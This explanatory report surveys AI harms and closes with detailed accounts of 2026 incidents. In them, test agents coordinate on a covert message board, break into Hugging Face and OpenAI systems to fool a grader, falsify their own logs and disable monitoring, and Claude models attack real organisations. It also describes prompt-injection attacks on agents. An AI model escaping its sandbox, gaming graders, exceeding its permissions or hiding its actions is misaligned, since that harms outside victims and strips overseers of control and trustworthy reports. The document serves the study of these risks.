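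In 2016, the security researchers John Seymour and Philip Tully presented a program that wrote phishing messages tailored to individual Twitter users. The best-known early warning is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 researchers from universities, companies and campaign groups published in February 2018. They argued that AI would do work that had needed skilled people, so more attackers could go after more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, including attacks on AI systems themselves.

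That is close to what the NCSC described in 2026, although the 2018 report looked only about five years ahead and the surge came more than eight years later. Amodei, Steinhardt and Yampolskiy were among its writers, so AI safety researchers recognized this danger early. The report also suggested that people might use powerful systems through a central provider without getting the technical details, two years before OpenAI sold GPT-3 that way.

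### Flattery and emotional reliance

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was far too agreeable and praised poor ideas. OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

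OpenAI traced the fault to training. During training, a model receives a score, called a reward, for each answer and learns to give answers that score well. The update added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and it released the update.

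Some lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to suicides. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide that April at age 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that its software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements could be true, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

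Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the version that OpenAI withdrew cannot have contributed to his death, and his parents' case concerns the ordinary product.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same percentage showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Neither figure shows that the chatbot caused anyone's distress, since many people would have turned to it because they were already in trouble.

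In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist mainly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He gave an early warning in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, writing that he was alarmed by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program.

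In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, warned that training on human approval could produce "sycophants", models that do whatever earns approval. A team led by Ethan Perez at Anthropic found in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, more than two years after researchers first measured the problem.

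These researchers mostly worried that flattery would make models less truthful and harder to supervise, and paid less attention to its effect on lonely users. A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

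### False information

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, researchers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. About 6% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the details.

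Chatbots did worse in a 2024 test by election officials and other experts. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that most of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. PBS adds that four of the five chatbots wrongly said Nevada would stop people registering weeks before the election. Error rates depend heavily on the questions, so the drop from a half to a seventh in two years may not be entirely due to improvement. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* does find that chatbots now avoid some obvious mistakes. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test published in May 2026 in which nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error.

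An error rate also doesn't show whether people end up worse informed, because they might have found something just as wrong elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this by asking 2,858 people to research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that both groups learned about the same amount. In a separate AISI survey, 13% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote in 2024. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a search engine.

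The British result is good evidence against the idea that chatbots generally misinform people. It does not show whether they are accurate about voting logistics, because the participants researched broad issues such as immigration and vaccines. A reader may still be better informed about immigration after ten roughly accurate statements and one false one, but a single wrong registration deadline may keep someone from voting.

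*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* explained in March 2021 why people would believe such mistakes. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued that a language model combines words according to patterns in its training data, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent text coming from a person who means something by it. To illustrate the possible harm, the paper cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". It also criticised large models' energy use and the prejudices they pick up from text on the internet.

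In September 2021, AI safety researchers Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better.

### Agents misled by what they read

An agent that reads a web page or an email may come across text that somebody wrote to mislead it. Language models receive their owner's instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell them apart, so if an email contains something that looks like an order, the agent may carry it out. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

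In August 2025 Anthropic offered 1,000 customers an agent that could use their web browser, and published the results of its own test attacks on the agent. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% of the time with them. In one test, an email claimed that the owner's mailbox needed clearing out for security reasons, and the agent deleted the owner's emails without asking. By November, Anthropic had reduced the success rate on a newer model to about 1%, which it still considered a meaningful risk. At that rate, if a million customers' agents each faced one such attack, about 10,000 attacks would succeed.

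There is much more evidence that such attacks are possible than that they have done great damage. In June 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could have let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an email, without any employee clicking on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Some attacks may go unrecorded because victims never learn why their agent did something strange.

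The underlying problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a "confused deputy", a program that has permissions its user lacks and lets the user misuse them. In his example, a program had permission to write to the folder that held a company's billing records. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file, and the program overwrote the records.

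Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. Safety researchers took it up almost at once, and a paper on it won a prize at a machine learning safety workshop before the end of that year. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that attackers could hide instructions for a model in web pages. OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to the web the following month. The danger was already public, but it had no complete solution and still has none.

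### Weights that nobody can recall

Some companies that publish weights now try to limit a model's dangerous abilities in training. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company had noticed that the model kept getting better at breaking into software as training continued. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The ability came from security material mixed in with general data and from security tasks among its training exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming.

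Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking skills it says it cut, with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, a model had three attempts to build a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
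| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the model's gain over K3. An attacker could recover some of the difference by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the uncut version solved in three. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails at a hard task will often fail at it again.

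Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep a freely available model from extending the limits of hacking ability, and it also argued that open models help defenders check old software. By its own figures, it met that aim, because the released model scores below a rival that people can already download and the uncut version would have scored above it. This also means attackers can get most of the removed ability elsewhere. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they would need the uncut version to check the comparison.

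People were arguing about open publication before any AI model had weights worth guarding. Alexander wrote his 2015 essay in response to the founding of OpenAI, which had promised to share its work. Safety researchers began to measure the risks after Meta released Llama 2. In October 2023, one group reported that it had removed the safety training from a version of that model for less than $200.

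Removing data may work better when a developer does it from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of all the data they used to train some small models. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models with more conventional safeguards could. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. Moonshot was upgrading a model whose weights were already public, so it could only hold back what the new training would have added.

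### Neglected by whom?

| Harm | Early warning | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and cyberattack | Security researchers, 2016 | Helped write the 2018 report |
| Emotional reliance | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Worked on flattery from 2021, less on reliance |
| False information | *Stochastic Parrots*, March 2021 | Published a test in September 2021 |
| Misled agents | Hardy, 1988, and Willison, 2022 | Took it up in late 2022 |
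| Open weights | Alexander, 2015 | Measured it from 2023 |

Emotional reliance and misled agents both show a delay of decades. But Hardy was writing about ordinary programs, and safety researchers took up the problem in language models within months of Willison naming it. They also worked on crime and false information early, but did not measure the danger of open weights for eight years. The table is compatible with earlier neglect, because most of this work began after 2016 and a few papers don't show that a subject was a priority.

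If the escape picture caused people to neglect these harms, those who held it should have neglected them more than those who did not. There is some evidence of this for crime. Alexander considered misuse in 2015 and ranked it far below losing control of a superintelligence. Anyone who expected a sudden takeoff inside one project had little reason to study criminals using weaker models, because there would be hardly any time for such crime before the takeoff. But this view was never universal, and by 2018 prominent safety researchers had co-written a report about those criminals.

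The escape picture may also have affected how people thought about persuasion. In Yudkowsky's role-play tests, a machine tries to talk one person into releasing it. A flattering chatbot also influences people through words, but it reaches millions at once and isn't trying to escape. Researchers who had spent years thinking about manipulation were well placed to study this, but they may have overlooked it because they pictured the target as a guard who could release the machine rather than a teenager using it. This explanation is a guess based on the texts, and nobody seems to have offered it at the time.

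Other causes are better documented. When OpenAI released its flattering update, researchers had been publishing on the problem for years and the company had discussed it internally, but it relied on measures of whether users were pleased. A company whose staff had never read a story about escape could easily have made the same mistake. OpenAI also knew about prompt injection when it connected ChatGPT to the web, and accepted the risk. Companies that publish weights likewise accept a risk, knowing that they cannot take the weights back.

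*Stochastic Parrots* met a different kind of resistance. Google asked Gebru, who helped lead its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She left in December 2020, before the paper was published. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

The critics also missed some risks. *Stochastic Parrots* says little about hacking or agents, perhaps because it doubts that language models can understand anything. On that view, a model only strings words together and could not break into the Linux kernel. The paper's warning about readers has held up better than its account of the models. The warning applies even to a model that understands a great deal, since such a model can still be wrong about a deadline in Michigan.

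### Does safety depend on the model or on its use?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general reason to look beyond the model. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when somebody asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's employees, there may be no way to tell from the request whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. A model that refuses every such request is useless for honest work, and one that accepts them will help some criminals. They conclude that the best defences usually come after the model has responded, in email filters, bank checks and well-maintained software. They would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have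 powerful models.

They apply similar reasoning to accidents. An AI can do serious damage only if somebody gives it power over something important, and they expect organisations to do that slowly, after it has proved reliable in less important work. In response to Bostrom's paperclip story, they argue that a company would be unlikely to put an AI in charge of a factory if the AI had never shown that it could interpret an instruction sensibly.

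The NCSC's report fits this account well. The attackers' models exploited familiar weaknesses that the systems' owners could have fixed. The setting also matters a great deal for agents. Willison pointed out in 2025 that the danger of data theft is greatest when an agent has access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send messages out. The attack fails if the agent lacks any one of these, even if the model is just as easy to mislead.

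OpenAI's 2025 update is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Only the model changed, while the users, the application and the purposes stayed the same. Within days the model was behaving in ways the company considered unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI noticed a faulty product and withdrew it, as other manufacturers do. That fairly describes how the problem ended, but the fault was still in the model.

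Both sides could cite the voting test. Bot Mutiny reports the test's finding that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic pointed to the setting, answering that part of the research had used its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers said they had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. A chatbot also includes a search tool and instructions from the company, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean the underlying model is poor.

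The argument applies even less to models with open weights, because the attacker chooses the setting in which the model runs. The victim still has defences, but they take time to improve. Martin notes that David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC report, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander, Kokotajlo and colleagues challenged the assumption that AI would be adopted slowly, arguing that doctors and other professionals had started using chatbots quickly, often without waiting for their institutions' approval. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this kind of argument. They cited a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

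The number of users has grown enormously since then, and companies now switch agents on by default for some business customers. This counts against the prediction that organisations will extend an AI's powers only after long experience, at least outside heavily regulated fields such as aviation. It doesn't refute the claim that the setting matters, because the setting matters more if people are careless about where they use AI.

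### What incident records leave out

Japan has a figure for data breaches because the law requires companies to report them, but nobody has to report that a chatbot gave them the wrong polling date or that an AI agent bought the wrong thing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, relies heavily on news stories, so its totals partly reflect what interests journalists. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit is far more likely to be recorded than a hundred people who gradually stopped seeing their friends.

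Records can also lag behind events. On November 3, 2026, the head of the NCSC warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise going back to September. The two statements may refer to different kinds of attack, but a reader checking the evidence in early November could reasonably have concluded that the danger was still to come.

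Incident counts also omit the times when nothing went wrong or the AI helped. Of the 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal intent to ChatGPT, some may have been talked out of it and others may have got worse, but we can't tell from the total which group was larger. Counts of hacking incidents have the same gap, because a model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's owner, who fixes it before anything happens. The British trial on political knowledge is unusually informative because it compared chatbots with what people would otherwise have used.

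Some harm never produces an incident. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example, could happen through thousands of decisions that each looked sensible. An accident inside an AI company enters the public record only if the company discloses it or the damage affects people outside the company.

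## Models that broke out of internal tests in 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. This was how the public first learned of the year's largest AI breakout. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. Anthropic's models also got out of tests that year, and at least two of the organisations they broke into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

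### A test that asked for an escape

In April, Anthropic described an earlier case in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on what the model can do and what risks it poses. During a test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. The model broke out and emailed the researcher, who was in a park at the time.

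The computer was meant to reach only a few approved services, but the model found a way onto the wider internet. Without being asked, it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic describes this as the model's effort to demonstrate its success.

The model was asked to break out, so doing so was not an escape, although the posts nobody asked it to make come closer to one. Anthropic also pointed out that the model had not reached the company's internal systems or its own weights. The test has the same limitation as Yudkowsky's role-play games, in which the player's job was also to get out. It shows that a model can break out of a secured computer, but not how often one would try without being told to.

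### Seven hundred agents attack another company

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

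OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But it let them install software from a server on its own network, and they found they could leave one another messages there. Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that this message board had about 1,200 agents by July 13, and more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

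The agents had worked out within hours how to get the flags by cheating. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a grader to reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the grader worked.

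OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were trying to beat. Any of them could have handed in its flag and passed, so the attack on another company did not improve their scores.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The average agent might behave differently, because most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and those that did were usually stuck on impossible tasks. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "clearly unethical".

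The agents used passwords that people had accidentally exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They reached five customer datasets before the company shut them out on July 13. Over the next six days, agents gained full control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

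OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. When heavy use by agents crashed the software server on July 4, the leaders who handled the failure did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board by July 8.

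About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale. For the test, OpenAI had switched off Sol's usual filters against hacking.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's evidence comes from two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. That excluded the first message boards, which appeared during training in May, and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigators had also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where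 noted in the report.

The investigators had records of about 1,300 agents' work, and many of the records were millions of tokens long. They could not read all of this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to METR, these assistants made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR found no case of an assistant lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

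At least 7% of the records were also unreliable because an agent had made them show a different action from the one it took. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

METR's totals are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. It counted the messages in a copy of the board, and it had records for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. Its explanation of why they acted depends more on excerpts that the AI assistants chose. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that in wording the report, it considered that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

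### Three organisations that were not part of the exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found that a Claude model had broken into a real organisation in six of them. Four of those six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three victims in all.

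In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a flag. Anthropic told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In the four runs against the same organisation, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it.

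The three incidents involved three different models.

- Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
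- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but it warns against drawing conclusions from three cases. The models faced different exercises, and Opus 4.7 might also have stopped if it had found the same evidence as the research model.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests a year should expect several such cases. The victims may not notice. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents happened in April, three months before Anthropic looked for them.

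OpenAI has disclosed two other similar cases, in which its models reached the public internet from tests that outside partners were running.

### Compared with the early story

| | Early story | Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | OpenAI's agents, July | Claude models, disclosed in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence? | Yes | No | No | No |
| One system or many? | One | One | About 1,200 agents, mostly copies of one model | One agent in each of six runs |
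| How did it get out? | It persuades a guard, or hacks its way out | Software flaws | Software flaws | A connection left open by mistake |
| Motive | Goals its makers do not share | A user told it to | To pass a test by cheating | To finish the exercise |
| Safeguards | A sealed machine and a guard | A secured computer with few connections | A restricted network, but no filters and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Safety training, but no filters or live monitoring |
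| What followed | The machine takes over | An email and some web posts | Break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI, which then stopped the tests | Break-ins at three organisations, after which Anthropic halted its hacking tests |

None of these models tried to persuade a guard to let it out, because no guard was watching closely enough. In July, the agents persuaded each other instead. One paused because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond its task, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents that had little time left and pressing them to sacrifice their own tasks to experiments that might help the rest.

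Lesser-known papers on confinement describe what happened in July better than Yudkowsky's dialogue does. The agents' message board worked much like the covert channels in Yampolskiy's 2012 paper, and Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2017 about falsified test results and flawed sandboxes. Neither paper described a case in which more than a thousand copies of a model helped one another, which is how the agents did things that METR thinks none could have done alone.

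The escape was temporary because the agents were still running on OpenAI's computers. The delay in noticing them did more damage than any difficulty in switching them off.

### An old warning or badly run tests?

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers had been warning people for years. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* treats the attack as evidence of misaligned AI. It argues that developers are training models to pursue goals with determination, and that such models could cause a catastrophe if they don't share human interests.

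Two older arguments support this reading. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that any channel useful to people is also useful to the AI. OpenAI cut off the internet but kept a server for installing software, which the agents needed for their work. The agents used that server both to communicate with each other and to get out. In 2022, four years before she helped investigate the attack, Cotra had argued that training a model to score well can teach it to do whatever the grader rewards, including things its developers would forbid. The July agents spent days trying to satisfy a grader that they had largely imagined.

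The other reading is that the companies ran their tests badly. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information and left a connection open. This explanation fits two of the three incidents fairly well, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

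OpenAI's incident also gives this side plenty of evidence. The company had invested heavily in software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That version may have had an advantage, because OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with the incident in mind. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) urged people in computer security to keep the event in perspective, but accepted that AI had made real advances in hacking.

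The number of incidents will not show which reading is right. The Center for AI Safety expects more of them because AI is improving much faster than computer security. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, also expects more, but partly blames an industry that deals with problems as an afterthought. The count will also rise when companies search their records more carefully, as Anthropic's count did in July.

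If badly run tests were the main problem, breakouts should become rare wherever developers isolate their models properly and monitor them, even as the models improve. If the early warning about escape from the lab is right, better models should keep getting past precautions that worked on earlier ones, and some should learn to hide from the monitoring.

One follow-up experiment supports the first prediction. OpenAI gave a model the same kind of test with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls, and found that its tendency to break into the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But that may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. As an invented example, if 2,000 of 40,000 agents (5%) would attack the systems around them, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20, and in July one agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

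Other evidence favours the second. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so the agents carried it into the test. They also got past a sandbox that OpenAI had tested beforehand. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Monitoring is a much weaker answer to the old warning if agents can disable it.

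Poor testing explains why the July attack went on for so long, but not why so many agents were inclined to join it.

### Already at work inside the company

The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI tested internally had fewer restrictions than the version customers could buy in July. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left off the filters, standing instructions and other controls that came with the customer version.

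The two usual pictures of AI risk do not prepare people for breakouts from internal tests. In the escape story, the developers know the model is dangerous and concentrate on containing it. When a company deploys a model, it adds safeguards to protect the public. A model in internal use can lack both protections, because it has not yet reached the stage at which the company adds those safeguards, and staff connect it to their own systems to make it useful.

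Anthropic's staff also recorded a few dozen significant incidents while using Mythos Preview outside formal tests, nearly all with early versions. Some versions searched for passwords that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. When a researcher asked one to stop a particular test, it shut down every similar test that anyone in the company was running. In rare cases, a model tried to hide that it had broken a rule.

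Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version as soon as the checks during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added 24 hours of safety testing before the model could work as an agent inside the company. The testers found no sign of hidden goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later wrote that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first put them to work. Its automated tests had trouble reproducing long sessions on connected computers, where the problems occurred.

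By most of Anthropic's measures, Mythos Preview behaved better than earlier models. The company explains the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to an expert climbing guide, who may be more careful than a beginner but still lead clients into greater danger because people hire experts for harder climbs. Staff likewise gave the better model more freedom and watched it less.

A threat model for internal use has to cover the permissions staff give a model, how closely they watch it, and how many copies can reach the same systems. It has to apply before anyone decides whether to release the model. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

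### Does European law reach a model that nobody sells?

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to two events. *Placing on the market* means first supplying a model or system in the EU as part of a company's business, paid or free. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for its first use, either to a customer or for the company's own use in the EU.

Putting into service applies only to systems, although the words "own use" seem to cover a model that a company keeps to itself. Under the Act, a system is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface. The heaviest duties for systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and AI research is not on the list. The separate duties for general-purpose models, such as testing them for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, depend on placing the model on the market.

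Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, argues that this leaves a gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The main model in the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. On this view, the model could pose the kind of danger the Act describes without being covered by it.

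*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes the opposite position, that the Act may cover models a company never releases. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. That suggests the duties might apply when internal use is essential to a product, as it could be for a model that writes training data for the next commercial model. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's research model would have contributed to products in this way.

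A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself, so Huxiu's reading is closer to the text of the Act. Andrš's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a model can cause the same damage whether or not it is for sale.

The July attack left the question open because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a public product. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report the July incident under the Act but may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July incident. It would have had a stronger case for not doing so if only the research model had been involved.

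The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. By the end of August, the Commission had confirmed asking AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the incidents as the first test of how the Commission will use these powers.

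Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went further on September 11, saying that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is a serious threat to a product like Sol but means much less for a research model, because a company cannot recall a model it never released.

### State laws and California's lawsuit

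California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first U.S. law to regulate developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident".

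It is unclear whether the July attack would qualify as one. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' false records might fit, but METR found that the agents meant to deceive an automated grader rather than people.

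New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident in July, two days after its security alert, so a 72-hour limit counted from the alert would have made little difference. A regulator might ask whether the 72 hours should have started in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents on the internet.

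The Frontier Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under existing law for misleading and endangering the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. Neither depends on whether OpenAI had released the model that caused the harm.

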